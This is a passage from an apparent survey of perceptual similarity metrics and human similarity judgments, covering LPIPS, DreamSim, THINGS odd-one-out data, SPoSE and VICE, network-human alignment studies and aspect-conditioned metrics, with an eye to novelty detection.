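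Trained features may work partly because some of them respond to patterns much as human vision does. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) tested networks on striped patterns of varying fineness and angle. They ranked each channel by how strongly it responded to changes in fineness where human eyes are most sensitive, and by how selective it was for angle. The top-ranked channels predicted people's judgments of image quality better than the bottom-ranked ones.

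Image quality metrics resemble human vision only partly. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) tests 34 metrics on classic tests of eyesight. LPIPS reproduced contrast masking, the way a busy background hides a faint pattern, while SSIM gave too much weight to very fine patterns. The metrics generally failed on contrast constancy, people's tendency to see clearly visible patterns as equally strong whether they are coarse or fine. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) applies similar tests to 45 newer image networks and finds that some, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, resemble human vision, again most clearly in masking.

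### Better classifiers, worse metrics

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its distances matched human judgments. They had tested networks from the early years of deep learning, and the conclusion did not hold up as classifiers improved.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained 722 networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. They then scored each network on BAPPS without fitting anything to human choices. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy up to a point and then fell. The best scores came from networks with accuracies between 20% and 40%. A ResNet (a common type of image network) with 6 layers scored 69.1, while one with 200 layers scored 67.6. A 3-layer network scored about the same as the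 200-layer one, though its accuracy was 45 percentage points lower. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with people was −0.84.

The same thing happened within a single training run. Large ResNets agreed best with people in the first few passes through the training images. After that, each time the training schedule lowered the learning rate, their accuracy jumped and their agreement with people dropped. Kumar and colleagues reached 70.2 by stopping a 6-layer network's training early and comparing activations averaged over the whole patch. This equalled the best version of LPIPS, which was trained on human choices.

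The cause of this decline is still unclear. One possible explanation is that a good classifier learns to disregard blur, because a blurred dog is still a dog, and its distances would then not reflect a difference that people see. Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. In a 200-layer ResNet, the gap between the distances to the farther and nearer copies stayed about constant during training while agreement with people fell. The decline also remained when they tried other distance formulas, single layers, fewer image categories and networks without shortcut connections between layers.

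The differences are small, and the large modern networks in Kumar and colleagues' study still beat SSIM by about four points. But the results mean that someone choosing a network for its distances can't rely on its accuracy.

Severo, Theis and Ballé went further and did without a trained network altogether. Their metric, LASI, starts from the fact that neighbouring pixels are usually related. It scans an image row by row, and at each pixel it fits a formula that predicts a pixel's value as a weighted sum of 12 neighbours earlier in the scan. The fit uses all the earlier pixels, with nearby ones counting most. The 12 weights describe the local texture, since they differ between smooth sky, stripes and noise. LASI then compares the two images' weights at each pixel:

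d(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ(x) − wᵢ(y)‖

where K is the number of pixel values and wᵢ the 12 weights at position i.

LASI needs no training images or human judgments, yet its scores on the six BAPPS test sets average 68.4%, half a point below AlexNet. Compared with the networks, it did worst on coloured images. LASI's overall performance suggests that people's choices on BAPPS depend largely on local texture, and that a metric can predict many of them without information about objects. Severo and colleagues question whether BAPPS is a valid test beyond small patches. They also used a technique that Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008 to construct images on which LPIPS and LASI each go wrong.

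LPIPS nevertheless became the most widely used perceptual metric, and researchers still adapt it. *CLPIPS* (2026) describes a version fitted to people's rankings of AI-generated images, which agrees with those rankings better than the original does.

### DreamSim and mid-level similarity

Two photographs of the same breed of dog may differ in pose, camera angle and background. LPIPS is a poor guide to such differences because it compares fixed positions and its weights come from tiny patches. The odd-one-out data from THINGS are also of little help, since they come from comparisons between different kinds of object. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "mid-level similarity" for what lies between these extremes. For images that share a general subject, this covers layout, pose, perspective, shape, the colour of the main object and the number of items.

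To collect similarity judgments, Fu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They gave it prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category, and made 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two alternatives from the same prompt. People then chose the alternative that was more similar to the reference. Fu and colleagues wanted choices that were instinctive and shared by everyone, so they collected votes over ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes each, and called the dataset NIGHTS, for Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity.

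They also checked some of these choices with a just-noticeable-difference test. People saw four images in a row, each for half a second, and said whether the first matched the third and whether the second matched the fourth. The metrics that best predicted the original choices also tended to predict which images people judged identical.

DreamSim combines three large networks: DINO, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It joins their feature vectors end to end and uses one minus the cosine as the distance. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.67% of each network's total. For each triplet, let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the reference to the two alternatives, and let s be 1 if people chose the second alternative and −1 if they chose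 the first. The training loss is

L = max(0, 0.05 − s(d₀ − d₁))

Suppose people chose the second alternative, with d₀ = 0.30 and d₁ = 0.28. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the distances further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

On NIGHTS triplets held back from training, the methods scored as follows:

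| Method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| DISTS, a metric designed for texture | 86.0 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined, untuned | 90.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with those for BAPPS, which includes examples on which people split. Fu and colleagues removed about 80% of their triplets because of disagreement or too few valid votes. The ceiling on the rest is close to 100%, but still below it. A triplet on which 80% of people agree has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting six votes for the majority answer, so some of the "unanimous" triplets would probably split a larger group. DreamSim's 96.2% therefore shows that it gets the easy cases right, but is little evidence of how it does on the ones people find hard.

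Fu and colleagues also tested DreamSim on a task closer to novelty detection. They used each of five metrics to find a given image's nearest neighbours among 30,000 pictures, and people picked the neighbour that looked most similar. On a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, people preferred DreamSim's neighbour 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%. A novelty detector benefits from finding the neighbours that people would choose, but the experiment did not measure how far away those neighbours seemed.

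### Testing a fitted metric on other judgments

DreamSim predicted judgments of the small patches in BAPPS better than its untuned networks did, even though it had never trained on them. Agreement with BAPPS rose for nearly every network that Fu and colleagues tuned on NIGHTS, but agreement with the THINGS odd-one-out choices fell. They take this to suggest that people making automatic judgments attend more to appearance than to category. That may be true of their task, but people also made the THINGS choices. It seems more likely that the two tasks draw on different senses of similarity, and that training on one moved the features away from the other.

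Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, examined the problem more broadly. Their UniSim-Bench brings together 25 datasets covering seven tasks. Most of the tasks ask for a choice between two items, and the others are to find the odd one out of three images and to retrieve matching pictures from a collection. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested a version of DreamSim that uses one network instead of three, alongside a CLIP network of the same design without the tuning:

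| Task | CLIP (%) | DreamSim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which image is closer to a reference? (NIGHTS) | 85.1 | 95.3 |
| The same question, average of three datasets | 78.0 | 85.7 |
| Which image fits a text better? | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Which caption fits an image better? | 75.0 | 73.7 |
| Which image has higher quality? | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Which image is brighter, sharper or more colourful? | 70.6 | 70.7 |
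| Which image is the odd one out? | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| Which pictures match this one? | 43.8 | 38.0 |

DreamSim improved on datasets that use the same question it was trained on, including two datasets it had not trained on, but its score fell ten points on the odd-one-out task. The losses on the text tasks are less surprising, because tuning only CLIP's image encoder can misalign it with the text encoder.

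The correct answers in the odd-one-out test come from category labels rather than human judgments. Two of the three images show things from the same broad class, but someone might reasonably group an orange fish with an orange flower instead. DreamSim's lower score therefore shows that its features separate broad categories less well than CLIP's, but doesn't show that they agree less with people. Together with the drop on THINGS, where the answers do come from people, the result still suggests that fitting mid-level judgments weakened the global structure of the feature space.

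Training on more kinds of judgment did not solve the problem. Ghazanfari and colleagues tuned the same CLIP network on data from four of the tasks at once, which raised its average on those four from 72.6% to 83.0%. On the odd-one-out task, which they had left out of training, it scored 61.9%, hardly better than DreamSim, and its retrieval score fell to 34.2%. A larger network lost more. However, two metrics fitted to judgments about images and text, PAC-S and ImageReward, beat their untuned networks on both tasks. Tuning on human judgments therefore does not always damage other abilities, but nobody has yet worked out which judgments are safe to tune on.

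*When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* reports that retraining networks on NIGHTS improves them on some standard vision tasks and harms them on others. LPIPS and DreamSim also give only one distance per pair of images, so they can't adapt when someone asks about a particular aspect, such as colour or pose. On an odd-one-out test that asked about particular aspects, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.2% agreement with people for LPIPS and 50.5% for DreamSim, compared with 67.5% between people.

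### From altered copies to new things

These experiments are most relevant to novelty detection when normal items all look nearly the same. If a factory camera photographs every screw from the same angle, a scratched screw looks like an altered copy of a good one. A metric that predicts which alterations people notice should therefore help find defects. It would still need a rule for which visible differences matter, because a screw lying a few millimetres to the left also looks different without being defective.

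A wholly new thing has no original, so a novelty detector has to compare it with many reference items that differ from it in subject, pose and background. The people in the BAPPS study never judged such pairs. LPIPS would compare an unfamiliar animal's head with whatever occupied the same part of each reference photograph. LASI also scores almost as well as AlexNet on BAPPS while describing only local texture, so a high score is no evidence that a metric would detect a horse with the wrong number of legs.

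DreamSim is closer to what is needed, since its triplets contain different individuals of the same kind. Its judgments might help a detector rank horses from ordinary to odd. But the filtering removed the triplets on which people disagreed, and most of the comparisons in such a ranking are close. The training loss also compares only distances from the same reference image. As the earlier example of four points on a line showed, a model can match people on those comparisons and still misjudge which of two horses is more novel.

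An altered copy of an image can look more like the original than another copy does and still look stranger. For example, a colour photograph of a horse could be copied once in black and white and once with a small third eye added to the horse. The black-and-white copy differs from the original almost everywhere, while the other differs in only a few pixels. Many people would probably say that the three-eyed copy is closer to the original, and nearly all of them would find it stranger. If a detector's reference set contained only the original photograph, its similarity judgments could match theirs perfectly and it could still give the black-and-white copy the higher novelty score.

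## Large surveys comparing networks with human similarity ratings

The odd-one-out choices from THINGS are the largest body of evidence on how people compare different kinds of object. Researchers have compared many image networks and language models with these or similar choices.

### What the THINGS choices cover

THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object, a broad sample of those that American English has nouns for. In the odd-one-out task, one photograph without a caption represents each kind.

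The 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets. Each pair of objects came up about eight times on average, so there is some evidence about every pair, but comparisons within a narrow category are much rarer. If 20 of the objects are birds, they form 1,140 triplets, and people would have judged only about five. When two birds appear with a spanner, nearly everyone picks the spanner as the odd one out, whichever birds they are. The choices therefore show much more about how broad categories relate than about which bird is closest to which.

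Hebart and colleagues more than tripled the initial set of 1.46 million choices. A model fitted to the larger set was no better at predicting new choices (its accuracy stayed at about 64%), but it was a little better at predicting similarities within categories.

### How SPoSE and VICE find dimensions

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, devised SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) to turn the choices into coordinates. Each object gets a list of numbers, none of them negative, and the similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that a person pairs object i with object j, and so picks k as the odd one out, is

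P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

This formula is a softmax, which turns any three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there were only two dimensions, food and redness, with values of (2, 1) for a tomato, (1, 0) for milk and (0, 1.5) for a lipstick. The similarity is 2 for tomato and milk, 1.5 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The model then predicts that 57% of people will pair the tomato with the milk, 35% will pair it with the lipstick, and 8% will pair the milk with the lipstick.

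The fitting program learns the dimensions from the recorded choices. It starts with random numbers in 90 dimensions and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. A penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers pushes those that explain little towards zero. In the first batch of data, 49 dimensions remained, and a typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. Hebart and colleagues found 66 in the full data. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them, including "animal-related", "red", "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related".

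The dimensions are easy to name largely because their values can't be negative. A dimension adds to the similarity of two objects only if both have some of it, and no dimension can cancel another. An object with low values on every dimension therefore has almost no similarity to anything, so the model will most likely pick it as the odd one out whenever the other two objects share a dimension. We can't tell from people's choices whether they would also call such an object strange.

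SPoSE predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, against a ceiling of 67.3%. In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every triplet of 48 objects from 48 different categories, and refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects. The refitted model predicted 59.2% of the choices among the 48 objects. Its similarities for pairs of objects, each averaged over many triplets, correlated at 0.90 with the human similarities. The dimensions also predict how typical people judge the objects to be of their categories, though less closely.

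Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) refined the method in *VICE* (variational interpretable concept embeddings). SPoSE's penalty shrinks large values as well as small ones, and the number of dimensions depends on a cutoff the researcher picks. VICE instead assumes that each value is either very close to zero or comes from a wide range. It estimates each value together with its uncertainty, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on it. On the full first batch, VICE was no more accurate than SPoSE, at 63.8%, but it needed about 44 dimensions instead of 52, and more of them reappeared when the fitting started from different random numbers. With only 5% of the training choices, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE did much better.

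Both methods store coordinates only for the 1,854 photographs in their data and cannot compute them for a new one, so a novelty detector would need a network that can.

### What makes a network agree with people

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues first tested networks "zero-shot", using their features without any fitting to human choices. Across all the networks, accuracy at recognising ImageNet photographs had a correlation of only 0.099 with accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices. Better classifiers did much better on similar triplets built from CIFAR100 category labels, where the odd one out was the image from a different broad class, so the task itself does not explain the weak correlation. Good classifiers had learned which things belong to the same class, but this did not bring their similarities closer to people's.

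A network's size and design had little effect on how well it agreed with people. Networks of different designs trained in the same way had similar odd-one-out accuracies, although their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. The training objective had a large effect, even among ResNets of the same size. Among networks that learned without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which are better classifiers. All five learn to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar features, but only SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to give different photographs dissimilar features. This may help because the odd-one-out task depends on differences between objects as well as similarities.

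Agreement with people also depended on the training data. Networks trained on images with captions, or on a collection of about three billion labelled images, generally did better than networks trained on ImageNet. Captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results, so more data of the same kind did not clearly help. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than comparable ImageNet networks did.

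The researchers then fitted a linear probe to each network. The probe is a square table of numbers, W, that stretches, shrinks and mixes the features x before the comparison:

Sᵢⱼ = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

Fitting chooses the W that makes the human choices most probable under the same softmax as in SPoSE, with a penalty on large entries. Fitting and testing use different objects, so a probe can't succeed by memorising the training objects. All the networks trained on captions or on the three billion images reached between 60% and 61.5%. That is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 67%, while VICE's 64% is about nine tenths. The probes also improved agreement with two other groups of 20 people, who had arranged 118 and 144 photographs on a screen. The networks therefore contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently.

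Networks represent some concepts better than others. To compare concepts, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the dimension on which the paired objects had the highest combined value. Most networks did well on food and animals but worse on royal objects and sports equipment. On sports triplets that people answered very consistently, ImageNet networks still made many errors, while networks trained on captions made almost none. Before fitting, however, the caption-trained networks were among the worst on vehicles.

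A mismatch between a network's similarity judgments and people's in one domain could distort a novelty detector there while barely changing the network's overall alignment score. For example, if the reference set consists of sports equipment and the network's features respond mainly to shape, a rolling pin might get a lower novelty score than a shuttlecock because it is shaped like a baseball bat.

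### Fine structure and coarse structure

A network can get respectable RSA correlations and odd-one-out scores just by grouping animals with animals and tools with tools. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, devised a stricter test. They took a table of human dissimilarities, computed with SPoSE, and a network's table for the same objects, and removed the object names from both. An algorithm then tried to match the rows of the two tables using only the pattern of distances.

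The algorithm, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D′ are the two tables, and Γᵢₖ says how much of human object i goes to network object k. The sum is small if objects that are far apart for people go to objects that are far apart for the network. Takahashi and colleagues ran the search 500 times per network and kept the assignment with the smallest sum. They then counted how many of the 1,854 objects had found themselves, and how many had at least landed in the right one of 20 broad categories.

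| Training | RSA correlation with people | Objects matched, best networks | Categories matched, best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Images without labels, then labels | about 0.45 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images and labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images without labels | about 0.4 | chance | chance (about 15%) |

RSA barely separates these groups. An exception in the table is the masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, whose RSA correlation was only about 0.1, or 0.25 after training with labels. The matching test, in contrast, separates the groups clearly. One CLIP network matched 26.2% of the objects, and most of its errors matched an object to a similar one. SimCLR, trained without labels, matched none. Even so, when Takahashi and colleagues grouped each network's features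 into clusters, SimCLR's clusters fitted the human categories nearly as well as those of networks trained with labels, so its features had the coarse structure but not the fine structure.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the fine structure depends on information from language, which they take to include category labels. The best support comes from versions of SimCLR further trained with labels, two of which rose from chance to about 10%. The advantage of captions over labels is less certain, because the CLIP networks also saw different images. More data did not explain the CLIP networks' success, since none of the three best had trained on the largest collection.

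The test is demanding and somewhat erratic. Several CLIP networks scored at chance when judged by the assignment with the smallest sum, although the search had found much better assignments earlier. A failed match also does not necessarily harm a novelty detector. If a moose and an elk have nearly the same distances to everything else, the algorithm can easily swap them, but a new animal's distance to the nearer of the two hardly changes. The test also has only one photograph per noun, so even a perfect score would not show whether a network can judge which of two moose is more unusual.

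### Language models

Language models can be tested in a similar way, with words instead of pictures. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Linhardt and colleagues used the cosine between a model's internal vectors to find which word's vector was closer to the third's, and counted how often that was the word most people had chosen.

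The best models agreed with the majority on 82% of triplets, exactly as often as the average person did. Size made no consistent difference. A model with 450 million parameters did as well as any, though it is tiny by the standards of language models. When the researchers asked the models directly, however, size mattered a great deal, as the results for one family of chatbots show:

| Model | Internal vectors (%) | Answers in words (%) |
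|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | 44 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 78 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 79 | 70 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 79 | 79 |

The similarities in the small models' feature spaces were much like people's, but the models could not use them to answer a question. A survey that only asks models for their choices would therefore underrate their feature spaces, which are what a novelty detector uses.

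The 82% score is less impressive than "human level" suggests, because models are compared with the majority's choice and a perfect model would score 100%. People who disagree with the majority probably do so on different triplets, but models can share an error. For example, when asked which word is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while all the pretrained models chose "rat". Each model's score is also slightly too high because it comes from the layer that did best on these same triplets.

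The models' distances match human judgments less well in size than in order. When nearly everyone agrees on an answer, a humanlike model should put one word much closer than the other, and when people are split, the two distances should be about equal. Linhardt and colleagues measured this as the correlation between human agreement and one minus the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger. The correlation stayed below 0.4 in every model, large or small, which is a drawback for novelty scores.

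Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied the SPoSE approach to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects, collected from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long superseded. The choices yielded 66 dimensions, which Du and colleagues found as easy to interpret as those derived from human choices. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. According to the news agency Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models agreed with people's choices better than the language models did.

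The matching number of dimensions is weaker evidence than their content, because the number in the human data grew from 49 to 66 as more choices were collected, and Du and colleagues collected as many choices as there are in THINGS, about the same objects. They describe the content of the dimensions as similar to that of the human dimensions but not identical. A related study, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated 20 million choices from an image network's features to compare its dimensions with people's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extends the comparison to 77 language models, with 35,000 choices each, and finds that agreement with people sometimes diverges from scores on standard benchmarks.

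Together, these later studies weaken the 2022 conclusion but don't overturn it. Training on language, whether captions or text alone, now seems the most reliable way to produce similarities that match human judgments. Using a larger network still doesn't guarantee a closer match, although larger networks give better answers when asked to judge similarity.

### Do networks converge as they improve?

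Some researchers expect the remaining differences to shrink anyway. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the hypothesis is that models approach a single ideal representation of the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. If human brains also approach it, better models should become more like people.

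Some evidence suggests that vision and language share a structure. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment that matched an image network's features to a language model's without any paired examples, much as Takahashi and colleagues did with people. The matching classified 51% of the small photographs in CIFAR10 correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites findings that a language model's vectors for scene captions correspond to brain responses in people viewing those scenes.

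The evidence that this similarity grows with model size is more disputed, because the usual scores can rise for other reasons. Wide networks can look alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the larger pair has more opportunities to get a high score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this by shuffling the items in one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how high the scores still are. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, this correction largely removed the growth with size for measures of overall structure, but not for the agreement on neighbours described earlier.

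The correction may be too strong. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend in overall structure, and concludes that convergence on this structure remains open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that a common measure of overall similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave 0.612 for trained language models but 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. A high score between two networks can therefore come from their shared design, so the raw score can't measure how much they have learned in common. The trained models may still have learned something in common, since random networks may resemble each other in ways that training erases.

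Ramidi and Scharp accept that the networks share structure but reject the inference that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data come from. These doubts matter less to the question of whether networks agree with people. Networks that converged because they all learned from photographs and writing made by people might well end up close to human similarity judgments. However, direct comparisons give little sign that size alone produces this agreement, and two networks can become more similar to each other without becoming more similar to people.

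### Why the best-fitting network may be the wrong one

Many of these comparisons rest on fitted probes, and it is tempting to read the network with the best fit as the most humanlike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this inference on cases where they knew the right answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the THINGS choices for each of 20 image networks.
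2. Adjust the randomness of each fitted network's answers until they are as inconsistent as those of different people.
3. Let one fitted network answer a set of triplets, as a stand-in for human participants.
4. Fit all 20 original networks to these synthetic answers from scratch, including the one that produced them, and test them on new objects.
5. Check whether the network that produced the answers predicts them best.

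They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The method succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, as the method repeatedly selected one CLIP network for data that other networks had produced. In a larger set of 30 networks, it correctly identified whether the source had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone only 73.7% of the time.

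A small example shows how fitting hides differences. Suppose two networks each have two features, one for animals and one for large things. Network A gives size three times the weight of animality, and network B does the reverse:

| | Network A (animal, large) | Network B (animal, large) | Both after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Whale | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
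| Bus | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before fitting, A pairs the whale with the bus, and B pairs it with the hamster. If people pair the whale with the hamster, B looks more human. But a probe can double A's first feature, divide A's second feature by three, and multiply B's first feature by two thirds. The two networks then have identical features, so we can't distinguish them by human choices about these objects, however many we collect.

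Fitting moves all real networks towards the human arrangement, though it doesn't make them identical. Avitan and Golan found that the networks the probe changed most were the hardest to recover, because other networks could often predict their answers better than they could themselves. Recovery was also harder when the fitted features varied in many independent directions. The number of adjustable weights was not the main cause, since the problem remained when the researchers compressed each network's own features to 500 so that every probe had the same number of weights.

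A less flexible probe makes the networks easier to distinguish but lowers their accuracy. The least flexible option uses the raw features, and the most flexible uses the full table W, which has about 4.2 million entries for a layer with 2,048 features. With the full table, several of the 20 networks came close to the ceiling on the real THINGS choices, and none was significantly better than all the others. Real experiments are also harder than the simulation because the simulation always included the true model among the candidates, while no one expects any of the 20 networks to be an exact copy of human vision.

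### When good prediction is enough

The fitted networks are still useful. A museum that wants to sort photographs of everyday objects by similarity can use whichever network predicts human choices best, even if its features work differently from human vision. Avitan and Golan make the same point about brain–computer interfaces, which need accurate predictions whatever the mechanism. Which network is right matters to scientists who want to explain human perception, and to anyone who uses the features on objects unlike those in the fitting data.

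Novelty detection often does that. Since texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, one network might recognise animals by their fur and another by their shape, and both could predict the THINGS choices equally well after fitting. Suppose the reference set consists of cups and the new item is a teacup covered in fur. The first network places it near the animals and gives it a high novelty score, while the second treats it as an ordinary cup. Most people would find the teacup odd, but an engineer couldn't tell from the two networks' scores on THINGS which one to use. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on images that make them disagree, and this teacup would be a good one.

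## How human similarity judgments vary with aspect, context and person

The comparisons so far have mostly treated human similarity as one target, pooled from many people's answers. But to say whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, people have to decide whether colour or shape matters more, and they may decide differently from one person or occasion to the next. A network trained to match people has to settle on one answer.

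### Similar in what respect?

Goodman objected that things can be alike in indefinitely many ways, so calling two of them similar means little until someone says in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, give the example of Mary, who says that John is similar to Bill. Nobody knows what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and then the word "similar" seems to add nothing to that fact. Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is undefined until something fixes the respects, but they argue that the comparison itself usually fixes them.

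In one experiment, the features students saw in a drawing depended on what they compared it with. The 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape with a bump that might or might not count as a fourth prong. Some students saw this shape next to one with three clear prongs, and the rest saw it next to one with four. On average, about 16 students described an ambiguous drawing in the way that matched the drawing beside it, and about 5 described it the other way.

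Similarity judgments also depend on the other options available. In a study by Tversky that Medin and colleagues describe, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Including Poland makes it natural to group the countries by politics, since Poland and Hungary were then communist, while including Norway makes it natural to group them by geography. A fixed table of distances between countries can't reproduce this reversal. Medin and colleagues also cite evidence that context changes how typical an item seems of its category, a judgment closely related to how strange it seems.

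Experimenters can tell people which aspect of similarity to judge. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, had separate groups of students judge triplets of the same 190 THINGS objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them. In one training example, the students judging by location learned to pair a chick with a tractor rather than with a parrot, because chicks and tractors both belong on a farm. Groups that judged the same aspect gave similar results whether they saw pictures or words.

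### A metric that takes the aspect as an input

Wang and colleagues built TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), an alternative to LPIPS and DreamSim that takes a phrase such as "lighting" or "dog pose" as well as two images. To train and test it, they collected about 1.04 million human judgments on 24,342 triplets of generated images. Each triplet came with about ten aspects, one of which was "overall".

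They designed the triplets so that each image would be odd in some respects and ordinary in others. In their example of a golden retriever in a park, the first dog lies in tall grass while the other two sit on a short lawn. The second picture has an overcast sky and a low camera angle. The third has autumn trees and a blurred background. For each triplet, five people dragged the name of each aspect onto the image that was odd in that respect, or onto "can't tell".

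TPIPS is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open model that turns images and text into vectors. Its training uses the same softmax as SPoSE, but the similarities depend on the phrase. The scores below are the chance that a randomly chosen participant picks the same odd one out as the model, where guessing gives 33.3%. Named aspects make up about nine tenths of the first column.

| Method | All aspects (%) | "Overall" only (%) |
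|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, before tuning | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| TPIPS | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| People, as reported | 67.5 | not reported |

DreamSim nearly matches TPIPS on overall similarity but falls far behind when the question names an aspect, because its answer doesn't change with the aspect. A slower version of TPIPS, which processes both images together, scores 64.7% on all aspects. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, rated the images two at a time. Gemini's score rose to 62.0% when it received all three images at once, as the participants did.

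The 67.5% figure for people overstates how often two people agree. Wang and colleagues square each image's share of the votes and add up the squares, which counts each vote as agreeing with itself. If five people split 3–1–1, this gives 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%, but only 3 of the 10 possible pairs of people agree, or 30%. With just under five votes per question, correcting for this lowers 67.5% to about 59%. Gemini therefore agreed with participants about as often as participants agreed with one another. TPIPS agreed with them more often, which is possible because a model can choose the majority answer every time.

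The corrected figure also shows that people still disagree when the aspect is named. On the difficult triplets that Wang and colleagues chose, two people who were both considering the lighting, for example, picked different images about four times in ten. TPIPS does not fully separate aspects either. When asked to compare pictures by the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

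### Direction and context

An aspect can also be too fine to name. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, used photographs of 16 species of birds, 13 of each. People saw a query bird and chose the most similar of two reference birds, or the two most similar of eight. This produced 112,784 comparisons of the form "the query is closer to this bird than to that one". Attarian and colleagues predicted them from the features of the classifier VGG, with the similarity

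s(q, r) = f(q)ᵀ W f(r)

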